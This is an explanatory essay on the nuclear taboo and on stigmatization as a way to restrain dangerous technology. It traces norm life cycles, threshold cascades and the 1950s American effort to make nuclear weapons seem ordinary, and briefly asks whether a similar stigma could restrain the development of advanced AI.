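# The nuclear taboo and stigmatization as a way to restrain catastrophic technology

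## What are the nuclear taboo and stigmatization?

The nuclear taboo is the belief that no state may be the first to use nuclear weapons in a war. Stigmatization is a deliberate effort to attach disgrace to a thing and to those who keep it. Political scientists use both ideas to explain why no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

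Hardly anyone predicted that nuclear weapons would go unused in war after 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), reports that about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In the 1950s American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Lt. Gen. James Gavin, who promoted small nuclear weapons for the battlefield, thought they would come to be seen as conventional arms because they were cheap, effective and easy to handle. Adm. Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the world to accept their use as soon as people could "lay their hands upon them". In 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow, quoted in Tannenwald's later book *The Nuclear Taboo*, said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at the most. By the 1980s the world's arsenals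 held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons, but no country had used one in war since 1945.

American approval of the 1945 bombings has fallen since, though it is hard to say by how much. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) reports that Gallup found 85 percent approval in 1945 and 53 percent in 1990. In June 2025, only 35 percent of Americans told Pew that the bombings were justified, while 31 percent said they were not and a third were unsure. Ten years earlier, 56 percent had called them justified, but that survey did not offer "not sure" as an answer, which probably explains some of the drop. The polls are weak evidence about the taboo itself, because someone can think Truman was right in 1945 and still recoil from using nuclear weapons again.

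### Who has the weapons, and on what terms

Nine states have nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They had an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm institute SIPRI.

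The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 rests on a bargain. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being, but they must pursue complete nuclear disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament, which is a standing grievance among states that have kept their promise not to acquire the weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025), a review of research on why states have not used nuclear weapons, traces the more radical aims of the 2017 treaty banning them partly to that dispute.

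Umbrella states have no nuclear weapons of their own but rely on an ally's for protection. Most are allies of the United States. A country can become an umbrella state quite fast. Tytti Erasto, a researcher at SIPRI, told the German broadcaster DW in 2026 that nuclear policy in Finland and Sweden, once known as nonaligned supporters of disarmament, had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO.

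An umbrella state hopes its ally will provide deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Goddard and Larkin distinguish two requirements for a deterrent threat. Carrying it out must hurt the attacker badly, and the attacker must believe that the threatener would do it. A threat can meet one requirement without the other. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation. Nobody doubted that it would hurt, but critics argued that an enemy might not believe the threat, because the policy left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide in a crisis.

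Deterrence is in tension with any norm against using nuclear weapons. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, calls this the usability paradox: deterrence requires some prospect of use, but weapons that are easy to use could lead to something monstrous. The nuclear taboo avoids part of this tension because it covers only first use, so a state that fires back after a nuclear attack does not break it. Testing a weapon or threatening to use one does not break it either, because Tannenwald defines "use" as dropping or launching a nuclear weapon for any purpose other than a test.

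### Taboo, tradition or plain prudence

Deterrence is also the standard explanation of why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and it plainly explains a good deal of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union. It explains much less about wars against enemies without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald's best case is the Gulf War of 1991. A small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the open desert, it would have killed few civilians, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States did not use one, just as it had not used one in Vietnam or in the years after 1945 when it alone had the bomb. Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them.

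Tannenwald concludes that leaders held back from using nuclear weapons partly because they or others thought it wrong. She argues that no explanation of the record is complete without this factor, though she does not claim that it explains all or even most of the record. She also grants that it is very hard to establish why something did not happen. The political scientist John Mueller has argued that rich countries were becoming less willing to fight major wars anyway and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the outcome. Tannenwald answers that there were still plenty of smaller wars, many of them between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons, where deterrence explains least about why the weapons were not used.

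A norm is a shared standard of what a given kind of actor ought or ought not to do. Norms can differ between kinds of actor, so under the NPT France may own nuclear warheads but Brazil may not. A taboo is a particularly forceful norm. Tannenwald takes the idea from anthropology, where it refers to things that people do not do, say or touch because they believe it would endanger everyone. The taboo is a bright line, so firing a nuclear weapon with a very small yield violates it as surely as destroying a city with a large one.

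She therefore defines the nuclear taboo as a "de facto prohibition against the first use of nuclear weapons". It is de facto because the nuclear-armed states have never accepted a legal ban. In a 1996 opinion, the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about non-use, from non-use itself. Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack could in principle result from luck or fear, without any taboo. The belief can also exist before there is much of a record of non-use. Political and military leaders were already using the word "taboo" in the early 1950s, only a few years after Nagasaki. The number of years without an attack therefore cannot establish whether there is a taboo. Tannenwald looks instead at how people talk about the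 weapons in public and in private, at the treaties that restrict them, and at changes in military policy that give them a smaller role. Talk is the weakest of this evidence, since leaders may say what audiences want to hear. Scholars of the realist school, who explain what states do by power and interest, doubt that anyone can tell the taboo apart from ordinary caution.

In the Gulf War example, a merely prudent president would weigh the consequences of using the small weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert and find them bad, because it might set a precedent that other states would later follow against Americans. This concern seems to be common. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), a survey experiment, found that Americans who oppose nuclear use do so mostly for fear of such a precedent. The prudent president would decide differently if the consequences were different. A president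 who felt bound by a taboo would either not weigh the consequences at all, or do so with a bad conscience and disregard the result.

The Canada-based political scientist T. V. Paul puts the president somewhere in between. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Paul, 2009) describes a long-standing obligation that nuclear states have observed because they agree that use would be catastrophic for people, the environment and the user's reputation. This account starts with the horror of the weapons' effects. Everyone knows how horrific those effects are, so a state that used the weapons would lose the esteem of others, and the prospect of that loss makes leaders deter themselves even when no enemy can deter them. Each year of restraint adds to the precedent.

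Paul thinks "taboo" is the wrong word for the non-use of nuclear weapons. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), his reply to Tannenwald's book, he points out that people under a taboo do not discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have military strategies that call for nuclear use in certain circumstances and have considered it in many crises. He thinks the tradition of non-use partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on states without the weapons, but warns that leaders could abandon it under strong enough material or political pressure.

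Paul has a strong case against the word "taboo". Tannenwald herself concedes that the prohibition lacks some of the usual features of a taboo. It allows some states to own nuclear weapons and prepare openly to use them. She defends the term on the grounds that leaders speak of a taboo and may act accordingly, whether or not an anthropologist would call it one. Scholars also disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Goddard and Larkin quote Harald Müller, who holds that a prohibition with exceptions is not a taboo, and contrast this with Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery's view that a stronger claim can override a taboo, as self-defence overrides the taboo on killing.

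The two accounts are closer than their labels suggest. A state loses esteem for an act only if others think the act is wrong, so the concern for reputation that Paul attributes to a president depends on an audience that already holds something like Tannenwald's belief. The accounts differ over whether leaders themselves have taken the belief to heart, and so over what leaders would do if they thought the audience would forgive them. Tannenwald allows that some countries have internalized the taboo more fully than others, where internalizing a norm means taking it for granted and no longer debating it. "Nuclear taboo" is now the usual name for the belief, which is best understood as real but of uncertain and probably uneven strength.

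### What it takes to stigmatize something

A stigma on a thing is a mark of disgrace that lowers the standing of anyone who owns, makes or defends it. The modern study of stigma starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who described in the 1960s how an attribute can discredit a person in the eyes of everyone else. Link and Phelan argue in *On Stigma and its Public Health Implications* that stigma requires four things to happen together: people pick out a difference and label it, they connect the label with bad qualities, they separate "us" from "them", and those who carry the label lose status and get worse treatment.

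Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applies this to states. She argues that full stigmatization requires loss of status and discrimination as well as a label. She gives the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt they appear to be, as an example of a label that falls short. A poor ranking can still affect how much development aid a country gets. Others may go on treating a stigmatized state as deviant even after it has changed its behaviour.

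Link and Phelan add that a group needs power to stigmatize another, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to shame a great power. They imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call certain staff "pill pushers", decide that pill pushers are cold and arrogant, and avoid them or joke about them. The staff still do not become a stigmatized group, because the patients have no power over their jobs or lives. The 122 states that adopted the ban treaty in 2017, none of them nuclear-armed, might be in a similar position. The treaty's supporters answer that they can recruit people who have some influence over the nuclear-armed states. According to *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the treaty's main goal is to start a debate inside those states and their allies.

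Campaigners also have to decide whether to stigmatize an act, an object, or an owner. The norm against deliberately killing civilians condemns an act, whatever weapon is used. The stigma against poison gas applies to the weapon itself. After the First World War, defenders of gas argued that it killed fewer people than high explosives, but this had little effect because people associated gas with poison and considered it illegitimate for that reason. Advocates of the ban treaty want to stigmatize both nuclear weapons and the states that possess them.

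Stigma can attach to using nuclear weapons or to owning them. Tannenwald describes a long contest between the traditional military view, that a weapon is only as bad as the use someone makes of it, and the view that any use of a nuclear weapon is wrong. The second view prevailed, so the stigma came to cover all nuclear weapons, including small ones. It has been much slower to attach to the countries that own them, at least the five whose possession the NPT accepts. If ownership itself is shameful, a government is stigmatized for as long as it keeps nuclear weapons, even if it never uses them.

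Some campaigners now want to make it disgraceful to build certain AI systems, while some developers and governments refuse binding limits on what they build. The campaigners are asking for a development norm, which forbids making or having a technology. The nuclear taboo is only a non-use norm, and nine states have kept and improved their arsenals under it. It is an open question whether disgrace could restrain a developer or government that has refused every formal limit.

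## How do new international norms arise and spread?

Most research on how norms spread between states starts from the "life cycle" described in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which is based on histories of women's suffrage, the laws of war and other causes. It divides the life of a successful norm into three stages. During the first, emergence, a few committed people persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Many norms never get past this stage, but if enough governments adopt one, a norm cascade follows, in which the rest adopt it quickly, partly because others already have. Women's suffrage has reached the last stage, internalization, since hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

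To detect a norm before everyone obeys it, Finnemore and Sikkink look for governments that try to justify going against it. A government has no need to justify something that nobody objects to. In the 1990s, for example, the United States repeatedly explained why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea.

### Emergence

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He wanted armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutral. Commanders regarded captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could protect the wounded and still win. Their efforts led to the first Geneva Convention.

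Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the efforts of people like Dunant to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea, which explain them better than self-interest does. They add that many norm entrepreneurs are pursuing their own interests as they have come to understand them. The suffragists, for example, worked for women's interests, but most women did not at first see their interests that way.

An entrepreneur's main tool is framing, or describing a familiar thing so that people see it as a particular kind of problem. Campaigners against the cutting of girls' genitals made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many people approve of male circumcision. They did much better when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which linked it to human rights norms that people already accepted. Some entrepreneurs also deliberately break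 the rules of good behaviour, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences, smashed the windows of government buildings and refused to pay taxes.

Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. Some build one for the purpose, as Dunant did. Others use an existing one such as the World Bank, whose staff influence which norms it promotes. Economists at the Bank resisted norms about relieving poverty because they could not quantify the projects' costs and benefits well enough to justify them as good economics. The organisation also affects how much pressure an entrepreneur can apply. The Bank has leverage over poor countries, but a network of campaigners facing a powerful state can rarely coerce it and has to persuade it instead. Anyone who wants a nuclear-armed state to disarm is in the same position as those campaigners.

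Governments usually write a norm into treaties or the rules of international organisations before it spreads widely. A written rule defines what counts as a violation and makes it easier to organise a response. The rules on chemical and biological weapons, for example, helped states to coordinate sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War. But law can also come later, as it did with women's suffrage, which began to spread rapidly before any international rule required it.

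### The tipping point

American campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but by 1930 only twenty countries had given women the vote. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, but afterwards they adopted it even without such pressure.

Twenty states were about a third of all the states in 1930, and Finnemore and Sikkink propose that a norm rarely tips into a cascade before a third of states have adopted it. Landmines fit the pattern. By May 1997 about 60 states, again roughly a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. That December, by their count, 124 states signed the treaty. (They write "ratified", but the treaty did not take effect until 1999.)

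It also matters which states are in the first third to adopt a norm. A state is critical if the norm's aim would be compromised without its support. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they produced mines, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. A country that neither made nor used mines was not critical. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without the support of every critical state, as the landmine ban did when the United States refused to join (a later section discusses the hold-outs).

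Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third figure, a rough regularity, as a tentative hypothesis. They say nobody has a theory of why or when norms tip. Scholars identify tipping points by looking back at norms that have already spread. To judge how well the figure predicts a norm's spread, they would also need to count the norms that reached a third of states and then stalled. The condition about critical states is more informative for nuclear weapons. The ban treaty's 122 backers were well over a third of the world's states, but none of them had any.

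### Why average opinion is a poor guide

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already explained how a cascade can start or fail. His main example is a crowd that might riot, but the reasoning applies to any choice that depends on how many others have made it. An actor's threshold is the number of others who must act before that actor will.

Suppose ten states are considering a treaty, and each has a threshold, the number of other states that must join before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 joins first. That is enough for the state with threshold 1 to join, which is enough for the state with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are in. If the state with threshold 1 instead had a threshold of 2, the first state would still join, but no state would be willing to be second, and the cascade would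 stop with one member.

F(n) is the number of states whose threshold is n or lower. If n states have joined by one round, F(n) will have joined by the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n. In the original group, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and the values rise to 10. In the altered group, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so the process stops with one state.

The average threshold in the two groups is 4.5 and 4.6, a difference too small for any poll of governments to detect. Granovetter found that outcomes can be just as fragile when thresholds aren't evenly spaced. He modeled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people ended up rioting when the standard deviation was slightly below 12.2, and nearly all of them did when it was slightly above. A more willing group can even end up with fewer members joining than a reluctant one. If all ten states had a threshold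 of 1, each would join once one other state had, but none would join because nobody would go first.

A campaign's prospects therefore depend on whether the sequence of thresholds has a gap, which average support does not show. Critical states can close a gap. Suppose the first state to join in the altered group is so respected that the others count it as two. Both states with a threshold of 2 now join, and the other seven follow.

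Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals wanted from what their group did, since one crowd can riot while an almost identical one breaks a single window. Similarly, some of the 124 governments that signed the landmine treaty may have joined only because so many others had, so the number of signatures does not show how many governments had come to think landmines were wrong.

Real governments are less exact than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) tested what happens if people sometimes act against their own thresholds. They simulated groups of 100, with the bell curve of thresholds set where small changes mattered most. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With a small amount of random behaviour, every cascade eventually succeeded, because someone acted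 before their threshold was met and got the stalled cascade moving again. In groups of ten, however, the outcome stayed almost as unpredictable as before. Nobody has measured the thresholds of actual governments, so these results are only suggestive. But the world's 190-odd states might be numerous enough for one unexpected supporter to revive a stalled campaign, while the nine nuclear-armed states, or the few companies that build the most capable AI, are closer to the group of ten.

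### Cascade and internalization

Once a norm has reached its tipping point, the governments that adopted it start pushing others to do the same. Finnemore and Sikkink call this socialization, and it consists mostly of diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards. Campaigners and international organisations also press governments to ratify treaties and then check whether they comply. The ICRC, for example, helped states teach their soldiers the new rules of war, and it publicised violations.

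Governments give in partly for legitimacy at home, because citizens judge their rulers against other countries and by what foreigners say about them. Governments also want to belong among states of their own kind, and leaders want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them. If these motives drive the cascade, governments that are insecure about their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Amy Gurowitz's argument that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms about refugees because it was less sure of its place as a political leader. Campaigns against great powers should therefore be harder, since great powers presumably worry less about their standing.

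In the final stage, a norm depends on law, the professions and government offices instead of diplomats. Professionals carry the values of their training into the ministries that hire them. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to value life above everything else, while armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. During the clean-up of the Mediterranean, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists. The staff of such agencies then apply the norm out of habit.

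An internalized norm is powerful because people obey it without considering the alternative. It is also hard to detect because nobody talks about it. When Paul objects to the word "taboo", he is in effect arguing that the norm against nuclear use has not been internalized.

### Who chooses the causes

Finnemore and Sikkink based the life cycle mainly on norms that succeeded. Those norms often had determined entrepreneurs with good organisations, but failed campaigns may have had them too. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, yet temperance never reached a tipping point. Drawing on Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, they explain this by arguing that norms spread best if they promise legal equality or protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to harm is short.

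This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, points out that they are no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has banned. Not every norm develops along a single path, either. Tannenwald, for example, traces the nuclear taboo to four pathways, which the next section describes. The life cycle is a fair description of how many successful norms spread, but a weak way to predict whether a new campaign will succeed.

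Potential norms that nobody campaigned for, and so left no history, are a bigger problem. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, observes that campaigners have got some weapons banned since the early 1990s, but at least as many comparable weapons never attracted an international campaign. She attributes the difference to the best-connected organisations in a field, rather than to norm entrepreneurs or states. These organisations act as gatekeepers, and other groups follow their choices. For weapons, the gatekeepers are mainly the ICRC and the campaign group Human Rights Watch.

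Her best-known case is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a group of campaigners had been warning about them since 2004, but other organisations almost completely ignored the warnings until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. Both gatekeepers had at first thought the subject was too much like science fiction.

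*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) used focus groups with people who work in the field to study how such organisations choose causes. When judging particular causes, participants talked most consistently about the nature of the issue and about relations between the organisations in the network. E-IR's *Review* of Carpenter's later book lists features that help a cause, including an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator and a credible solution. These features are not always enough. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter gives the example of infant male circumcision. Health workers and families in many countries have long campaigned against it as a violation of children's rights, but the main human rights organisations have shown little interest.

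*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) argues that the gatekeepers have less control than this. It studies six disarmament campaigns through interviews, the careers of individual campaigners and the links between organisations' websites. The ICRC endorsed a landmine ban only in February 1994, more than a year after six other groups had founded the campaign. A small organisation called Article 36 publicly demanded a ban on autonomous weapons in March 2012, and Human Rights Watch published its own report that November.

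In their account, a small circle of professionals moves between organisations and looks for causes that suit its skills. When a campaign winds down, its staff and methods become available for the next one. The campaign against cluster bombs, which began in 2003, had the same leadership as the landmine campaign, plus one more group. In this account, career ambitions matter alongside the altruism that Finnemore and Sikkink emphasise.

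Their evidence weakens Carpenter's argument but does not refute it. Human Rights Watch was one of the six founders of the landmine campaign, so one gatekeeper was present from the start. The coalition against autonomous weapons also formed only once Human Rights Watch was involved. All six campaigns they studied got started, so they can say little about causes that nobody adopted. In both accounts, a fairly small group of insiders decides which norms get an international campaign, and it may pass over a serious danger for reasons that have little to do with its severity.

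### Opposition and decay

In their account of the norm life cycle, Finnemore and Sikkink describe new norms competing with older ones but say little about organised opposition. When campaigners turned to small arms around 2000, American gun-lobby groups strongly opposed them. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen recount, Human Rights Watch became wary of the political consequences of seeking a ban on transfers. In 2003, Amnesty International and Oxfam set up a separate coalition without it and campaigned for a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Opponents of a norm can frame the issue their own way, build organisations and find friendly governments, just as its promoters can, and their task is often easier because they only need to keep things as they are.

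Disputes over a norm continue after it is widely accepted, and they are not always a bad sign. The political scientist Antje Wiener argues that a norm nobody may question cannot be legitimate, so regular argument about it is healthy. Many states without nuclear weapons, for example, refuse stricter inspections under the NPT until the nuclear powers make progress on disarmament. Most of them have no wish to build a bomb and are protesting against an unequal bargain. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020) that disputes about how a norm applies to a case can leave it intact or even strengthen it, whereas disputes about whether it is valid tend to weaken it.

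Even a norm that looks internalized can regress. Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) examines the ban on torture, which had seemed very secure. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers in the Bush administration redefined torture so narrowly that interrogators could use methods such as waterboarding, and senior officials later defended those methods in public. McKeown argues that the norm life cycle can run backwards, with revisionists inside a powerful government taking the role that norm entrepreneurs have at the start. The norm was weakened but survived, as President Obama's 2009 ban on the methods showed.

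Thresholds show how withdrawal from a treaty could spread. Granovetter mentions the possibility of a "reverse bandwagon", in which people who drop out cause others to do the same. Suppose the original ten states have all joined, and the one with threshold 0 leaves for good. The state with threshold 9 now has only eight other members, so it leaves too. The state with threshold 8 then has only seven, so it also leaves, and the departures continue until no members remain. Internalization should prevent this, because a government that takes a norm for granted no longer decides whether to follow it by how many others do.

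The landmine ban is now facing this kind of test. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. They had kept to the ban while they felt reasonably safe, which suggests they had accepted the norm without fully internalizing it.

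## How did the norm against nuclear use form?

Tannenwald traces the nuclear taboo to four pathways: pressure on governments from society, the use of moral argument in power politics, the choices of individual leaders, and repeated non-use that came to be expected. She says it emerged in the 1950s. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, governments began to build the taboo into treaties and military policy.

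In 1945 the atomic bomb could have become either an accepted weapon or a stigmatized one, because the Second World War had left a precedent for each. The first was the bombing of cities. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, at least as many as died immediately at Hiroshima, and the US Air Force planned to drop atomic bombs on enemy cities in any future war. The second was poison gas, which armies had used successfully in the First World War but largely avoided in the Second. In June 1945 the Franck report, written by scientists on the bomb project, suggested that public disapproval might make the atomic bomb unusable too. American officials disliked the comparison with gas. When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan, the War Department and Gen. Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project, tried to play down the evidence.

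### Four pathways in the documents

Public pressure appears in government files by the time of the Korean War. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing, but that world opinion would react very differently. The bomb, he wrote, had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was actively considering its use, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington. (The next section asks how much of this public feeling the protest movement created.)

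The second pathway was the use of moral argument as a form of power politics, mainly by the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had a larger conventional army than the United States and relied less on nuclear weapons, so it had less to lose from a ban on their use. It regularly proposed such a ban in the 1940s and 1950s while building its own bombs. Western governments mostly refused any ban on use without verified disarmament, and American leaders regarded the proposals as propaganda. In 1950 the communist-led World Peace Council started the Stockholm petition to prohibit nuclear weapons, which 500 million people signed. China's leaders backed it in the hope of keeping American bombs out of Korea.

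Tannenwald argues that Soviet propaganda worked because it matched what many people already felt. American officials also thought it was working. At a US National Security Council meeting in February 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of Soviet success in setting atomic weapons apart from all others.

The United States helped establish the category of weapons of mass destruction. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, drafted a joint statement with Britain and Canada that called for eliminating atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction". Bush later said he had mainly meant biological weapons. The UN General Assembly repeated the phrase in its first resolution, in January 1946. In August 1948 a UN commission formally defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic explosives, radioactive materials, lethal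 chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

This definition classified weapons by type, so even the smallest atomic shell counted as a weapon of mass destruction, while the fleet of bombers that burned Tokyo did not. It also put the atomic bomb in the same category as poison gas, an association Groves had tried to prevent.

Truman is the main example of the third pathway. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he saw reports and photographs of the damage and ordered a halt to further atomic bombing. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the bombs to the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission and refused to let the military have them. He said the bomb was no ordinary weapon, because it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people".

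But Truman also began an enormous nuclear build-up and never promised to refrain from using the bomb. According to the *1952 FRUS Staff Study*, an American government paper, his policy from September 1948 required the military to be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and left the decision to the president. The government deliberately did not decide for or against using them in a future war. Truman did establish that a nuclear attack needed a different kind of decision from any other attack. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president first, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

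The last pathway resembles custom in law, where people come to feel bound by what they have always done. A year without a nuclear attack adds to the custom even if the only reason was a shortage of bombs. After Korea, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about the precedent that non-use had set. Gen. K. D. Nichols, the Pentagon's chief promoter of nuclear weapons, had urged their use in that war partly to show that the United States would use anything in its arsenal. Repetition can explain why people increasingly expected restraint, but not why leaders held back the first few times.

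### The attempt to make nuclear weapons ordinary

Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953 and soon tried to end the bomb's special status. Small nuclear weapons for the battlefield had just become available, and they looked cheaper than large armies. In a meeting that February, he suggested considering them for use on Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles in Korea that was off limits to attack because of the truce negotiations and was now full of enemy troops. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles brought up the moral objections to the bomb and said the government should try to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons.

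Eisenhower and Dulles agreed at a March 1953 National Security Council meeting that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time, and he wanted to start changing that opinion at once.

Dulles made his best-known remark on the subject at the National Security Council on 7 October 1953, near the end of a long argument about whether the country could afford its defences. The defence secretary, Charles Wilson, asked whether the United States intended to use the weapons it was spending so much on. Eisenhower replied that the military should count on using them in a general war but should not plan to use them in "minor affairs". Dulles then repeated his view that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". The same official wrote up all three meetings in paraphrase, so "taboo"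 may have been that official's word for what Dulles said. Dulles's aim is clear either way, since he soon argued for it in public.

On 29 October the National Security Council adopted the policy as NSC 162/2. Under it, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions" in the event of hostilities. The State and Defense Departments immediately disagreed about what this meant. Walter Bedell Smith gave the State Department's view in his *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State to the President* (1953). The military could plan on having the weapons and should take over most of the custody that Truman had denied it. But the president would still have to decide case by case whether to use them, because using them might widen a war or lose the United States its allies.

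After a summit in Bermuda, Dulles told the National Security Council in December 1953 that Britain and France had shown "very stubborn resistance" to treating atomic weapons as normal, even if the fighting in Korea resumed. Winston Churchill expected worldwide revulsion if the United States used them first, and said the British feared Soviet retaliation against their cities. In a later talk with Eisenhower, however, he seemed more worried about announcing a plan to use the weapons than about using them. Eisenhower understood him to mean that the two countries should plan to use them if necessary and keep quiet about it.

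Military planning for nuclear use went ahead anyway. In December 1954 NATO adopted a strategy of using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, against a Soviet conventional attack. The United States sent large numbers of them to Europe.

Dulles meanwhile took his case to the public. In December 1954, during a crisis with China over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, he told reporters that American policy would gradually come to treat atomic weapons as conventional ones for tactical purposes. He spoke again in March 1955 about the effects of small atomic weapons and suggested using them to crater airfields. One official immediately told him that even a small weapon exploding at ground level would cause some local fallout, according to the official's file note, *Discussion with the Secretary* (1955). Eisenhower backed Dulles the next day, saying he saw no reason not to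 use atomic weapons on strictly military targets. In the newspaper report *Use of Atom Weapons*, Senator Mike Mansfield called this a "dangerous new doctrine" that might lead to national suicide.

The policy also reduced the government's options. In April 1955 a correspondent quoted in *Atomic War* (1955), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported that Washington could no longer defend Quemoy and Matsu effectively without atomic weapons, although it was moving away from defending them at all. Eisenhower nonetheless kept up the argument, calling smaller atomic weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment" at another news conference, quoted by Time.

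By 1957 Dulles had concluded that the public was not ready to treat nuclear weapons as conventional. The Defense Department wanted a new policy that treated them as conventional "from a military point of view" and planned for their use in local wars. Dulles told the National Security Council in May 1957 that he accepted this as inevitable but that it was too early. He believed that even the smallest American weapons were about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that if the United States used them in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had once seen Germany. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that weapons a tenth or a twentieth the size of the Nagasaki bomb were in development. Dulles had not known this, and he pointed out that the allies did not know either.

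The Council adopted the "conventional" wording anyway, after Eisenhower had softened other parts of the text. The campaign failed to change public opinion, but the military kept planning to use nuclear weapons. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed their nuclear policy. That August he said that the new hydrogen bombs were tremendously powerful, but less powerful than world opinion in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Fear of fallout from nuclear tests had made it even harder to present the weapons as ordinary. The administration was still divided over the "conventional" wording when Eisenhower left office in 1961.

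### Korea: too few bombs, then an armistice

Much of the evidence about leaders' motives comes from Tannenwald's study of four American cases: the bombing of Japan in 1945, and the decisions not to use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. In Korea in 1950, Truman's Joint Chiefs gave military reasons for holding back. They had too few bombs to use any in Asia when Europe mattered more, saw few useful targets, and feared that a disappointing result would weaken deterrence elsewhere. Other officers disagreed. In March 1951 a Johns Hopkins research group reported that there were many large targets, but found American forces badly prepared to hit them.

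Tannenwald points out that officers who favoured nuclear use tended to find suitable targets, while those who opposed it did not. She adds that Truman's dislike of the bomb had slowed planning for battlefield use. Both points are plausible, but they make her explanation harder to test, because even a lack of targets can then count as evidence of the taboo.

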